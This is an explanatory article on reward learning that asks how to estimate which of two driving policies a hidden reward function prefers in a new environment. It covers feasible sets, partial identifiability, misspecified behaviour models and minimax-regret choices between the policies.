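# Estimating which of two policies a hidden reward prefers in a target environment

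## The question and the setting

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person or other agent wants from evidence about their behaviour and judgments. It models the agent's preferences as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for a function that fits the evidence. Learning from demonstrations is usually called inverse reinforcement learning, while learning from comparisons between pieces of behaviour is called preference-based reinforcement learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback. The learned function can be used to estimate which of two fixed ways of behaving the agent would prefer in a given environment, and by how much.

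Suppose an observer has recorded a driver, Anna, for a month in Lyon. A company in Marseille has two driving programs and wants to know which one Anna would prefer there. She has never driven in Marseille or seen either program drive. The recordings give some information about what she cares about (speed, smoothness, the distance she leaves to cyclists), but traffic in Marseille behaves differently, and neither program drives the way she does.

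### Environments, policies and returns

The standard model for this kind of problem is the finite-horizon Markov decision process. An episode, here one trip, lasts a fixed number of steps H, the horizon. At each step the world is in one of finitely many states s, such as the car's position on the road and the cars nearby, and the driver takes one of finitely many actions a. The transition probabilities p give the chance of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state, the action and the step number, not on how the car got there. The model also needs a starting state, or a probability for each possible one.

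A policy π gives, for every state and step, the probability of taking each action. Both driving programs are policies, and so is Anna's own way of driving.

A reward function r assigns a number rₕ(s, a) between 0 and 1 to taking action a in state s at step h. A trip's total reward is the sum of these numbers over its H steps. The expected return J of a policy is the probability-weighted average of that total over all the trips the policy could produce, so J lies between 0 and H. In this model, "Anna prefers program 1 in Marseille" means that program 1 has the higher expected return there under Anna's reward.

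Using the average J to represent Anna's preferences is a substantive assumption, because an average ignores spread. A program that is usually excellent but occasionally terrifying can have the same J as one that is dull every day. Someone who cares about the spread itself needs a different model.

The last definition does most of the work later on. The visit distribution d of a policy lists, for every step h, state s and action a, the probability that the policy is in state s and takes action a at step h:

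dₕ(s, a) = P(state at step h is s, and action at step h is a).

At each step these probabilities add up to 1. Expected return follows from them in two moves. First, the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so J is the average reward at step 1, plus the average reward at step 2, and so on up to step H. Second, the average reward at step h is the reward of each state and action times the probability of meeting it, which is dₕ(s, a) · rₕ(s, a) added up over all s and a. Hence

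J = Σ dₕ(s, a) · rₕ(s, a) = ⟨d, r⟩,

where the sum runs over every step, state and action. The angle brackets are the ordinary notation for multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products.

In a small example with invented numbers, a trip in Marseille has two steps, and the road is either clear or jammed. The driver can overtake or keep lane. Every trip starts on a clear road. After overtaking, the car runs into a jam with probability 0.4, and after keeping lane with probability 0.1. Program 1 always overtakes and program 2 always keeps lane. We assume for now that Anna's reward is visible and the same at both steps.

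| State and action | Anna's reward | Program 1, step 1 | Program 1, step 2 | Program 2, step 1 | Program 2, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear, overtake | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| jammed, overtake | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| clear, keep lane | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| jammed, keep lane | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The four right-hand columns show the two visit distributions. Program 1 has an expected return of 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.36. Program 2 has an expected return of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.19, so Anna prefers program 1 by 0.17.

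In the formula, the policy and the environment determine d, and r contains all the preferences. If the traffic in Marseille were denser, so that overtaking led into a jam with probability 0.9, the reward column would stay the same, but program 1 would drop to 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1.06 and Anna would prefer program 2.

The formula is also linear in r, so halving every reward halves every expected return, and the return under the average of two reward functions is the average of the two returns. Adding 0.1 to every reward at one step raises every policy's return by 0.1, because the visit probabilities at that step add up to 1. The formula applies to a single recorded trip too. Its visit distribution d consists of ones and zeros, so ⟨d, r⟩ is the total reward of that trip.

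### What the observer knows

Anna's reward, r*, is hidden. The observer has feedback, meaning any observation that restricts what r* can be, such as the recordings from Lyon or Anna's verdict that one stretch of driving was better than another. Feedback always includes an assumption that connects the data to r*, for instance that Anna drives about as well as possible by her own standards. If that assumption is wrong, the observer may have ruled out r*.

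The observer also has the two programs and some access to the target environment, where they are to be compared. The observer may know Marseille's transition probabilities and can then calculate both visit distributions, or may have recordings of each program driving there and can estimate the distributions by counting. Either way, the observer lacks only the factor r* in ⟨d, r*⟩.

Lyon and Marseille must share one list of states, one list of actions and one horizon. Otherwise a reward function learned from Lyon would have no entries for some of what happens in Marseille. The sharing is less of a guarantee than it sounds. If Marseille has trams and Lyon has none, a common list of states can include "tram ahead", and the recordings from Lyon will still contain nothing about how Anna feels about trams. (Lyon does have trams. Any feature that one city has and the other lacks will do.)

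### Why learn a reward, and why it may not be unique

An observer could skip the reward and store Anna's policy instead, as a table of what she does in each state. The case for inferring the reward goes back to Stuart Russell, who in 1998 described a reward function as the most succinct and transferable account of an agent's preferences. It is succinct because a policy needs an entry for every state at every step, while a reward may depend on only a few features. In *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) ran simulations on a toy road with twelve states, three actions and five steps. A full reward function on that road has 180 entries, but they let the reward depend only on which of three objects the car meets, so three numbers describe it. A reward is transferable because it still applies when the environment changes. In the jam example, the transition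 probabilities changed but the reward column did not, and repeating the multiplication gave the new preference. A stored copy of Anna's policy could not have been used to compare the two programs, because neither program is Anna's policy.

In practice, the transfer has mostly not happened. Lazzati and Metelli write that reward learning has succeeded only at imitation and at reward design (teaching a system a task that its designer has in mind). They mostly blame partial identifiability, where more than one reward function is consistent with the feedback even with unlimited data. The set of all consistent reward functions is called the feasible set.

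Their example is a speeding driver. Nobody can tell from the footage alone whether the driver likes speed or is late, and the two explanations lead to different predictions of how the same person would drive with time to spare. A second version of the example adds numbers. The driver, who is late, does 100 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. On a day without hurry, the driver would still do 100 km/h under the first explanation, but 50 under the second. The guess that minimizes the largest possible error is 75 km/h, which is off by 25 at most but matches neither prediction.

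The formula ⟨d, r⟩ shows why more footage does not help. Let the state include a mark, "late" or "not late", that stays fixed during a trip. Under reward 1, driving fast earns 1 at every step and driving slowly earns 0. Reward 2 is the same when the driver is late, but when the driver is not late, driving slowly earns 1 and driving fast earns 0. All the footage comes from late trips, on which every policy has a visit probability of zero wherever the mark reads "not late". The two rewards differ only in those entries, so they give every policy the same expected return on late trips. More of the same footage would therefore leave both rewards in the feasible set.

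If the target environment consists of trips without hurry, a program that always drives fast has an expected return of H under reward 1, and a program that always keeps to the limit has 0. Under reward 2, the fast program has 0 and the slow one has H. The two rewards agree on everything the observer has seen, but they disagree about these two programs as much as rewards between 0 and 1 can.

Some ambiguities are less damaging. If r* and r* plus a constant both fit the feedback, the constant changes both returns equally and cancels in the comparison. If r* and half of r* both fit, the observer still knows which program Anna prefers, but not by how much. Demonstrations and pairwise comparisons leave this second ambiguity open if the observer assumes that Anna always picks the better option, because halving every reward reverses no choice. Many models instead assume that she sometimes errs,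 and errs less often the more the options differ in reward. With unlimited data and a known level of noise, the observer can then rule out half of r*, because it predicts more errors than she makes. Only ambiguities of the late-driver kind can reverse the answer. The size of the feasible set is therefore a poor guide to whether the feedback is good enough. That depends on how much the rewards in the set disagree about these two policies in the target environment.

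### Where the formulation comes from

Researchers have long known that different preferences can produce the same behaviour, and they still study the problem. Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, call it one of the central difficulties of inferring preferences from behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, formally analysed how much ambiguity remains for several popular kinds of data when the data are unlimited. Their framework gives a yes-or-no answer about whether all the rewards in the feasible set lead to the same result for a given use of the reward.

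The feasible set will usually contain rewards that differ at least slightly about the margin between two policies. Lazzati and Metelli therefore extended the framework with a measure of error. For each use of a reward, they define the error from substituting another reward for r*, then look for the substitute with the smallest worst-case error. They were responding to earlier researchers, some of whom assumed enough feedback to shrink the feasible set until the ambiguity no longer mattered. Such feedback is often unavailable. Others let the algorithm pick a more or less arbitrary reward from the feasible set and used it only for the purpose the algorithm was built for, which rules out using the reward elsewhere.

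*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning: Choosing the Best Reward*, which Lazzati and Metelli submitted on 10 January 2025, introduces the comparison of two policies as a worked example. In the section "A Use Case: Transferring Preferences", the application is "understanding" which of two policies the hidden reward r* prefers in a target environment. They define this as estimating the difference between the two policies' expected returns, and they judge a stand-in reward by its error in that difference. At this stage the main product was still a reward function, though they remark that this task does not strictly require one, because the reward is only used to get a number.

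The paper has since been renamed. The website of ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists it as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning Problems*. The abstract there presents a general framework instead of a best choice of reward. The paper's only algorithm, Rob-ReL, is for problems "aimed at assessing a preference between two policies", which the earlier version used as an illustration.

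Our problem resembles two better-known tasks, finding an optimal policy and imitation. Finding an optimal policy means searching all policies for the best one in the target environment. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2026) does this to carry a demonstrator's behaviour into new environments. In our problem, the two candidate policies are already given, and neither has to be good. Imitation means doing as well as the demonstrator in the environment where the demonstrator acted. In that environment, the late driver's two rewards are interchangeable because driving fast is best under both.

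## Turning feedback into constraints on the hidden reward

Each piece of feedback comes with an assumption that turns it into a condition on r, and the rewards that meet this condition are the feedback's feasible set. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) lists the usual assumptions with their feasible sets, and the table below covers the main ones. Here dᴱ is the demonstrator's visit distribution in the source environment, where the observer recorded her, and J*(r) is the highest expected return any policy can reach in that environment under r. For comparisons, dᴬ and dᴮ are the visit distributions of the two options, and q is the probability that the person picks A.

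| Feedback | Condition on r | Type of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrator | ⟨dᴱ, r⟩ = J*(r) | convex |
| Demonstrator within t of optimal | ⟨dᴱ, r⟩ ≥ J*(r) − t | convex |
| Maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator | her policy maximizes expected return plus β times its randomness | linear equations |
| Hard comparison of two trips, B preferred | ⟨dᴬ, r⟩ ≤ ⟨dᴮ, r⟩ | linear inequality |
| Comparison of two trips with known q | ⟨dᴬ, r⟩ − ⟨dᴮ, r⟩ = log(q/(1 − q)) | linear equation |
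| Comparison of two policies | as for trips, with the policies' visit distributions | linear |

A linear condition uses the entries of r only in a weighted sum, so its boundary in the space of rewards is flat. A condition is convex if the average of any two rewards that meet it also meets it, and all linear conditions are convex. Convexity matters because a computer can efficiently find the smallest and largest return difference among the rewards that meet a set of convex conditions. The return difference, ΔJ(r), is the expected return of program 1 minus that of program 2 in the target environment, under a reward r.

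### Demonstrations

Take a two-step road in Lyon with the same transition probabilities as the first Marseille example: overtaking leads into a jam with probability 0.4, keeping lane with probability 0.1. Every trip starts on a clear road, and Anna always overtakes, jam or no jam. Suppose the observer assumes that she drives optimally and that r is the same at both steps. Then overtaking must earn at least as much as keeping lane on a clear road, and also in a jam. Overtaking at the first step must also be worth the extra jams, which works out as

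0.7 × r(clear, overtake) + 0.3 × r(jammed, overtake) ≥ r(clear, keep lane).

All of these conditions are linear. In general, "optimal" means that Anna's policy does at least as well as every alternative policy, and each alternative contributes one linear inequality. Even Lazzati and Metelli's toy road has too many alternatives to list, with 3⁶⁰ (about 4 × 10²⁸) policies that pick one definite action in each state at each step. But the observer only needs the best policy's value, J*(r), which backward induction finds directly by working back from the last step and choosing the best action in each state.

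Many rewards pass the test. The all-zero reward passes because every policy is optimal under it. Every constant reward also passes, as does every scaled-down copy of a reward that passes.

The test can also reject Anna's true reward, r*. Under the rewards in the earlier table, she should keep her lane in a jam, where overtaking earns 0.2 and keeping lane earns 0.5. The best policy has an expected return of 1.48, and hers has 1.36. Because the observer assumed that she was optimal, he drew the opposite conclusion about jams and ruled out r*. If he had assumed only that she was within t of optimal, r* would have stayed in the feasible set for any t of at least 0.12.

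With any slack t above zero, near-optimal demonstrations alone can never settle which program Anna prefers. If every entry of r is at most t/H, no policy can collect more than t, so every policy is within t of optimal. All these small rewards therefore stay in the feasible set whatever Anna does, and some favour program 1 while others favour program 2 (unless the two programs have identical visit distributions).

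A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator also makes mistakes, but they follow a pattern. She maximizes expected return plus β times the entropy of her policy, a measure of how random her actions are. In a one-step problem, this makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(r/β). At the last step on a clear road, with Anna's rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 and β = 0.2, she would overtake 73 percent of the time. An observer who knows β can recover the reward gap from that frequency, as 0.2 × log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.2, whereas an optimal demonstrator would reveal only which action was better.

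For longer trips, the feasible set contains every reward between 0 and 1 of the form

rₕ(s, a) = β log πₕ(a | s) + Vₕ(s) − Σ pₕ(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′).

Here π is Anna's policy, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and Vₕ(s) is the value to her of being in state s at step h, including the entropy bonus. V is zero after the last step. The observer knows everything on the right except V, and any choice of V predicts the same driving, so one number per state and step remains free. In the source environment, these numbers cancel when the observer compares two policies. On average, the value of each later state is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the value of the starting state, and both policies share it. Such a driver also tries every action now and then, so the recordings eventually cover every state that any policy can reach. With unlimited recordings and a known β,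 the observer could calculate Anna's exact return difference between any two policies in Lyon, but the cancellation fails under other transition probabilities.

### Comparisons

Suppose Anna watches two recorded trips. On trip A the car overtakes on a clear road and then overtakes in a jam. On trip B it keeps its lane on a clear road twice. If she picks B, the hard comparison gives

r(clear, overtake) + r(jammed, overtake) ≤ 2 × r(clear, keep lane).

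Her rewards satisfy this, with totals of 1.0 and 1.2. They would also satisfy it with totals of 1.0 and 1.01, so the observer learns nothing about the size of the gap.

The Bradley-Terry model replaces the single verdict with a probability. If Gᴬ and Gᴮ are the total rewards of the two trips, Anna picks A with probability q = exp(Gᴬ)/(exp(Gᴬ) + exp(Gᴮ)). Dividing q by 1 − q gives exp(Gᴬ − Gᴮ), so the difference in totals is log(q/(1 − q)). In the example she would pick A about 45 percent of the time, and log(0.45/0.55) recovers the difference of −0.2. One such comparison fixes one weighted sum of the entries of r and leaves r otherwise unconstrained.

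The formula assumes a noise level of 1. With noise level β, the difference is β log(q/(1 − q)), so the observer needs to know β to use it. The observer can sometimes detect a wrong β. Totals on a two-step trip can differ by at most 2, so at noise level 1 nobody should pick the better trip more than 88 percent of the time. If Anna picks B 95 times out of 100, no reward fits, and the observer has to lower the noise level or give up the model.

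In a comparison of two policies, Anna judges two ways of driving instead of two trips. Lazzati and Metelli describe showing a person videos of two other drivers and asking who drives better. The two drivers may want quite different things from the person judging them, and the observer learns only about the judge. (If Anna could watch both programs in Marseille, her verdict would settle which one she prefers, and only the margin would remain unknown.)

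A policy comparison can supply information that no number of hard trip comparisons can. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either w or −10 with equal chances. The risky action is better on average only if w is above 10. But for any positive w, a person who compares outcomes ranks the win first, the safe result second and the loss last, so the ranking can't show whether w is above 10. Asking the person to compare "always take the risk" with "always play safe" shows which policy is better in one question. Lazzati and Metelli present policy comparisons as new, but Knox and colleagues note that Skalse and colleagues had already analysed something closely related, preferences between probability distributions over trips.

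### Combining feedback, and the problem of scale

If all the assumptions are true, r* meets every condition. The observer therefore keeps only the rewards that meet all of them, which is the intersection of the individual feasible sets. New feedback shrinks this intersection unless the new condition already followed from the old ones. An intersection of convex sets is convex, so the observer can mix demonstrations and comparisons freely. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm accepts near-optimal demonstrations and hard comparisons of trips and of policies. They write that it extends easily to other convex conditions, such as demonstrations from someone who drives almost as badly as possible, or a statement that one policy is worth at least some fraction α of another.

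Near-optimal demonstrations and hard comparisons cannot determine the scale of the reward, however many the observer collects. Scaling down a feasible reward doesn't reverse any comparison and shrinks the demonstrator's shortfall, so the scaled reward remains feasible. The all-zero reward is also feasible, so a return difference of zero is always possible.

The all-zero reward also prevents contradictory answers from emptying the feasible set. If Anna picks B over A on Monday and A over B on Tuesday, the two conditions together force the totals for A and B to be equal. An observer who sees only the resulting set might think Anna is indifferent when one of her answers was a mistake.

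A single comparison with a known q other than one half rules out the all-zero reward. If the other feedback has already narrowed the set to scaled copies of one reward, that comparison also identifies the right copy, provided the observer has the correct value for β. If the observer assumes a noise level of 1 and the true level is 0.5, every inferred difference is twice its true size. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about demonstrations. A demonstrator with a different noise level from the assumed one behaves exactly like a demonstrator with the assumed level and a rescaled reward, so more demonstrations do not remove the error.

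A wrong scale preserves the order of the two programs only if Anna judges all comparisons with equal care. Otherwise the observer scales some differences more than others and can infer the wrong preference.

### When the assumption about behaviour is wrong

A stricter assumption gives a smaller feasible set, but the set is no use if r* is outside it. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how wrong an assumption about a demonstrator can be before the conclusions fail. In their set-up, a learner with unlimited data assumes one rule that leads from reward to behaviour, while the demonstrator follows another. The learner settles on a reward that explains the data under the assumed rule. They then ask whether this reward is certain to have the same optimal policies as the true one or, more demandingly, to rank all policies in the same order.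 An observer comparing two arbitrary programs needs something like the ranking guarantee.

The assumption of optimality does not guarantee the right ranking even when it is true, and it tolerates no error under either test. Maximum causal entropy guarantees the right ranking if the learner is wrong only about the noise level. The same holds for Boltzmann rationality, where the probability of an action grows exponentially with the return the demonstrator could expect from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. Boltzmann rationality tolerates much more error if the learner only wants the right optimal policies, since the demonstrator then only has to take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. But knowing the optimal policies is little help in comparing two mediocre driving programs. None of these assumptions guarantees even the right optimal policies if the learner is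 wrong about the transition probabilities in the source environment or about how steeply the demonstrator discounts future rewards.

The ranking test in these results is pass-or-fail, so a reward that swaps two almost equal policies fails just as one that reverses the whole order does. Skalse and Abate expect small mistakes about transitions or discounting to produce similar rankings, but they leave that case for later work. An observer with only two programs doesn't need a guarantee about every pair, so the results are reason for caution but don't prove that the comparison will go wrong.

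Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no simple rule for how preferences produce behaviour will ever describe people exactly, because a full account would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong behavioural models led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better models to smaller ones. Learning the rule and the reward together from the same recordings does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a learner that prefers simple explanations will then always face degenerate solutions.

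Hyperbolic discounting is a well-documented departure from the standard rules. It gives a reward n steps away the weight 1/(1 + kn). In their paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate give the example of a gym membership, with k = 1. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the later benefits have a reward of 30. At the start, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person buys. After that, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so someone who follows the preference of the moment goes home. Without discounting, the full plan is worth 13, but this person gets −1. An observer who assumes near-optimal behaviour would have to allow a shortfall t of at least 14 to keep the true reward in the set.

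Limited attention causes a different kind of failure. In a simulated driving scenario, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tried to reproduce the behaviour of a driver with limited attention by fitting rewards, a noise level, a rate of random choices and a discount rate. The best fit behaved much more noisily than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also point out that people often act on information that the data leave out, which can make the inferred rewards misleading. For example, a driver who brakes for a cyclist whom the camera missed can seem to value braking itself.

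It is probably safer to set t somewhat too large than too small. As in the example of Anna in the jam, a somewhat larger t widens the set of candidate rewards, while a t that is too small excludes the true one. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers similar evidence from a test of wrong noise levels in small simulated grid worlds, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations. Slightly underestimating the demonstrator's rationality did less harm than overestimating it, though the test covered only one algorithm and artificial demonstrators.

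### Do people compare trips by summed reward?

Both kinds of trip comparison in the table assume that people judge a trip by its total reward. Knox and colleagues doubted this and tested it by teaching people a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid. The rewards were given as dollar amounts, so the researchers knew the reward function and could examine the choice rule separately. After removing people who had not understood the game, they had 50 people, who gave 1,812 preferences between short stretches of play.

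Their alternative to summed reward is regret, which measures how far the decisions in a stretch fall short of the best possible ones. They illustrate the difference with two cars near a brick wall. One is heading straight for the wall but has not hit it yet, and the other has just avoided a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second car's reward, so summed reward ranks the car that is about to crash higher, whereas regret ranks the car that escaped higher.

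Knox and colleagues scored each model by its cross-entropy loss, where lower is better and pure guessing gives 0.69. The regret model fit better, with a loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for the summed-reward model, but both scores are much closer to guessing than to perfect prediction. The regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often when trained on small portions of the data, while with larger portions both models always did.

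The objection is weaker for complete trips, because regret and summed reward predict the same choices when two trips start in the same state, run to the end and involve no chance. The wall example depends on the clip ending before the crash. When chance is involved, the two models can still disagree. For example, a driver who overtakes on a blind bend and happens to meet no oncoming car may have both a high summed reward and high regret. Regret is also harder for the observer to work with, because the condition "A has less regret than B" compares two quantities that each depend on optimal behaviour under r, and the set of rewards that meet it is generally not convex.

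Most existing work still assumes summed reward, according to *SP3O* (2026), which proposes a choice model between summed reward and regret. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) instead tested ways to make people's choices fit a given model. Participants came close to the intended rule, whether summed reward or regret, when the researchers displayed the relevant quantity next to each stretch of play or trained them to use it. Displaying the quantity requires already knowing the reward, so it can't help find a hidden one. Training is possible in practice, but when a follow-up had people apply it to a new domain, it had no effect for one of the models, perhaps because of fatigue. Rewording the question helped only in some settings. An observer should therefore decide whether Anna is to judge the decisions or the outcome, and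 ask her for exactly that.

The Bradley-Terry model makes a further assumption that the observer can check. Because each trip has a single total, log(q/(1 − q)) must add up across comparisons. If Anna picks B over A 73 percent of the time and C over B 73 percent of the time, she must pick C over A 88 percent of the time. Any other figure leaves the feasible set empty. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) says that violations are common but researchers rarely check for them, and it reports substantial intransitivity in real data. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports similar violations in language models' choices, which were too large for random noise to explain in nearly every combination of model and dataset.

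The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles arise because different attributes dominate different comparisons. Anna may choose between A and B by speed, between B and C by comfort, and between C and A by the distance to cyclists. The survey also covers answers pooled from several people with different preferences. In that case there is no single r* to find, and pairwise answers cannot show how the group divides, which requires rankings of at least three options.

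## Giving a number, a verdict or a choice

The feasible set gives the observer a range for the return difference ΔJ, from m, the smallest difference that any feasible reward produces, to M, the largest. With that range, the observer can estimate how much Anna prefers program 1, state which program she prefers, or decide which one the company should install. These three answers can disagree, because a positive estimate does not always mean that Anna prefers program 1 or that the company should install it.

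If the range is [0.01, 1.63], Anna certainly prefers program 1, but the observer hardly knows by how much, since the midpoint of 0.82 could be wrong by as much as 0.81. If the range is [−0.01, 0.03], the observer can't say which program she prefers, but knows the difference to within 0.02. The company then loses at most 0.03 per trip whichever program it installs.

| Output | Best answer from the range alone | Guarantee if r* is in the feasible set |
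|---|---|---|
| Number | (M + m)/2 | wrong by at most (M − m)/2 |
| Verdict | program 1 if m ≥ 0, program 2 if M ≤ 0, otherwise none | never wrong, but often unavailable |
| One program outright, when m < 0 < M | program 1 if M > −m, program 2 if M < −m | loses at most the smaller of M and −m |
| Random choice, when m < 0 < M | program 1 with probability M/(M − m) | expected loss of at most −mM/(M − m) |

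### Which program does she prefer?

*Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) addresses the same difficulty in decision analysis, where a person compares a few alternatives and the analyst wants to rank the rest. The method keeps every value function that fits the comparisons instead of picking one. Alternative a is necessarily preferred to b if every compatible value function ranks a at least as high as b, and possibly preferred if at least one does. For two policies, program 1 is necessarily preferred when m ≥ 0 and possibly preferred when M ≥ 0. When m < 0 < M, each program is possibly preferred to the other, but neither is necessarily preferred.

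For example, suppose that the reward depends only on which of three objects the car meets, a ball, a square or a triangle, and that each object has a reward between 0 and 1. In the target environment, program 1 meets the ball 0.6 times more per trip than program 2 on average, and meets the square and the triangle 0.3 times less each. Then

ΔJ = 0.6 × ball − 0.3 × square − 0.3 × triangle.

Without feedback, the range is [−0.6, 0.6]. If Anna says that the ball is at least as good as the square, the range shrinks to [−0.3, 0.6]. A reward that values only the triangle gives the lower limit. If she also says that the ball is at least as good as the triangle, the range becomes [0, 0.6], and program 1 is necessarily preferred. Greco and colleagues point out that new comparisons add necessary preferences and remove possible ones, so the two relations converge.

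"Preferred" here includes ties, which hard comparisons can never rule out. In the example, a tie requires all three objects to have the same reward. An observer willing to assume that they don't can say that she strictly prefers program 1.

Adding near-optimal demonstrations with a positive slack t doesn't help the verdict, because any reward that agrees with the comparisons also fits the demonstrations once it is scaled down enough, and scaling down doesn't change the sign of its ΔJ. The demonstrations can still rule out larger versions of such a reward, which narrows the range of possible ΔJ and improves both the estimate and the choice of program.

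### Which program should the company install?

The company has to install a program even when there is no verdict. It loses up to −m in expected return if it installs program 1 and Anna prefers program 2, and up to M if it installs program 2 and she prefers program 1. In an experiment on their toy road, Lazzati and Metelli compared two policies and found a range of [−0.62, 1.02], so choosing policy 1 risks a loss of up to 0.62 and choosing policy 2 risks up to 1.02. Policy 1 is therefore the safer choice. Choosing by the sign of the midpoint gives the same result, because M is larger than −m exactly when M + m is positive.

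Randomising reduces the worst expected loss further. Let w be the probability of choosing policy 1. If the hidden reward favours policy 1, the company loses the difference with probability 1 − w, so its expected loss is at most (1 − w)M. If the hidden reward favours policy 2, its expected loss is at most w × (−m). Raising w makes the first of these smaller and the second larger, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

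(1 − w)M = −wm, which gives w = M/(M − m).

Substituting this w into either side gives a worst expected loss of −mM/(M − m). For the road experiment, w is 1.02/1.64, or about 0.62, and the worst expected loss is 0.39, well below the worst loss of 0.62 from choosing policy 1 outright. This criterion is called minimax regret because it minimizes the maximum expected loss, or regret.

The random choice has a lower worst-case expected loss, but it does worse than choosing policy 1 outright under the simulation's true reward. The true difference was 0.39 in favour of policy 1 (it equals the worst expected loss by coincidence), so the random choice would lose about 0.15 on average, whereas choosing policy 1 would lose nothing.

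Equal probabilities minimize the worst expected loss only when M = −m. Lazzati and Metelli describe a one-step problem with two feasible rewards. Under the first, action 1 earns 1 and action 2 earns 0. Under the second, action 2 earns 1 and action 1 earns slightly less, say 0.9. Always taking action 1 loses at most 0.1, while mixing the two actions equally loses 0.5 under the first reward, although Lazzati and Metelli suggest that the equal mixture is better. The range for action 1 minus action 2 is [−0.1, 1], so the formula gives action 1 a probability of 0.91, with a worst expected loss of 0.09.

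The formula comes from work on treatment choice in economics, much of it by Charles Manski and Jörg Stoye. Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, considers a planner who divides a population between a familiar treatment and a new one. In one example, pupils in a school district complete 2.7 of four high-school grades on average. Nothing is known about a new preparatory programme, so its average could be anything from 0 to 4. The new average minus the old one therefore lies in [−2.7, 1.3], and the planner should give the new programme to 1.3/4, or 32.5 percent, of the pupils. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, credit Manski with showing that this is the only rule with the smallest worst-case regret when the planner knows the range exactly.

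A planner could instead maximize the worst-case return, a criterion called maximin. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that in a large class of problems this means keeping the status quo regardless of the data. They add that every rule is typically optimal by this criterion if both options are unknown and can be arbitrarily bad. The same is true in Anna's case whenever the all-zero reward is feasible, because both programs then have a worst-case return of 0. Regret avoids this problem because it measures only what the company could have gained by choosing the other program.

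### Objections to randomising

Manski uses an imaginary epidemic to illustrate the case for dividing a population between treatments. The disease kills everyone who goes untreated. There are two treatments, but nobody knows which one works, and taking both is fatal. If everybody gets the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If half the population gets each, half will certainly live. Manski thinks one can reasonably argue for either policy. He also notes that a single patient can't diversify, because each person gets only one treatment.

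The company's risk depends on whether it can divide its trips between the programs. If it runs program 1 on 62 percent of a large number of trips and program 2 on the rest, its average loss per trip will be at most about 0.39, whatever Anna's reward is. If it instead tosses a coin once, with the same weights, and installs the chosen program everywhere, 0.39 limits only the average loss over possible tosses. The coin may land on program 2 when program 1 is better by 1.02, and the company then loses 1.02 on every trip. A company that must install one program permanently could reasonably choose program 1 without a toss, since its loss would then be at most 0.62 per trip.

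Randomising also treats identical people differently. Manski distinguishes equal treatment before the draw, when everybody has the same chance, from equal treatment afterwards. Democracies usually insist on equal treatment afterwards, as with income tax, but they accept equal chances for jury service and random tax audits. Nobody is treated unequally if Anna is the only passenger, but if the company uses her preferences to choose for thousands of similar passengers, some of them will get the worse program because of a draw.

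Montiel Olea and colleagues add that randomised rules can be inconvenient because they can require running two policies side by side. They consider banning such rules, but some non-randomised rules can imitate a randomised one almost perfectly by making the choice depend on fine details of the data. They call these imitations unattractive and unnatural. For example, a rule that chose between the programs by the last digit of the recording's file size would satisfy the ban, but its choice would still be effectively random.

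In Manski's setting, dividing the population also produces evidence. In the school example, the range narrows as results arrive, and the share of pupils in the new programme rises from 32.5 percent to 40, 50, 70 and finally 100 percent. The company can't count on this benefit. Running both programs in Marseille shows how they drive, but the observer lacks Anna's reward, which traffic data don't contain. Anna would have to take a ride with each program and say which she liked better.

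### When to ask another question

Research on preference elicitation, which designs questions to find out what someone wants, uses the same quantities. The pairwise maximum regret of program 1 against program 2 is the largest amount by which program 2 could be better than program 1 under any feasible reward. Here, that is −m, and the pairwise maximum regret of program 2 against program 1 is M.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) compares a policy with every other policy, so the worst case includes both a reward and a rival policy. Finding it exactly requires an optimization with a binary variable for each state and action, which can be slow. With only two policies, the rival is fixed and only the reward varies, so finding the worst case is an ordinary linear program if all the constraints are linear. But comparing only two policies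 can't reveal that both are bad. Policy 1 may have almost no regret against policy 2 even though a third policy would be far better than either under every feasible reward.

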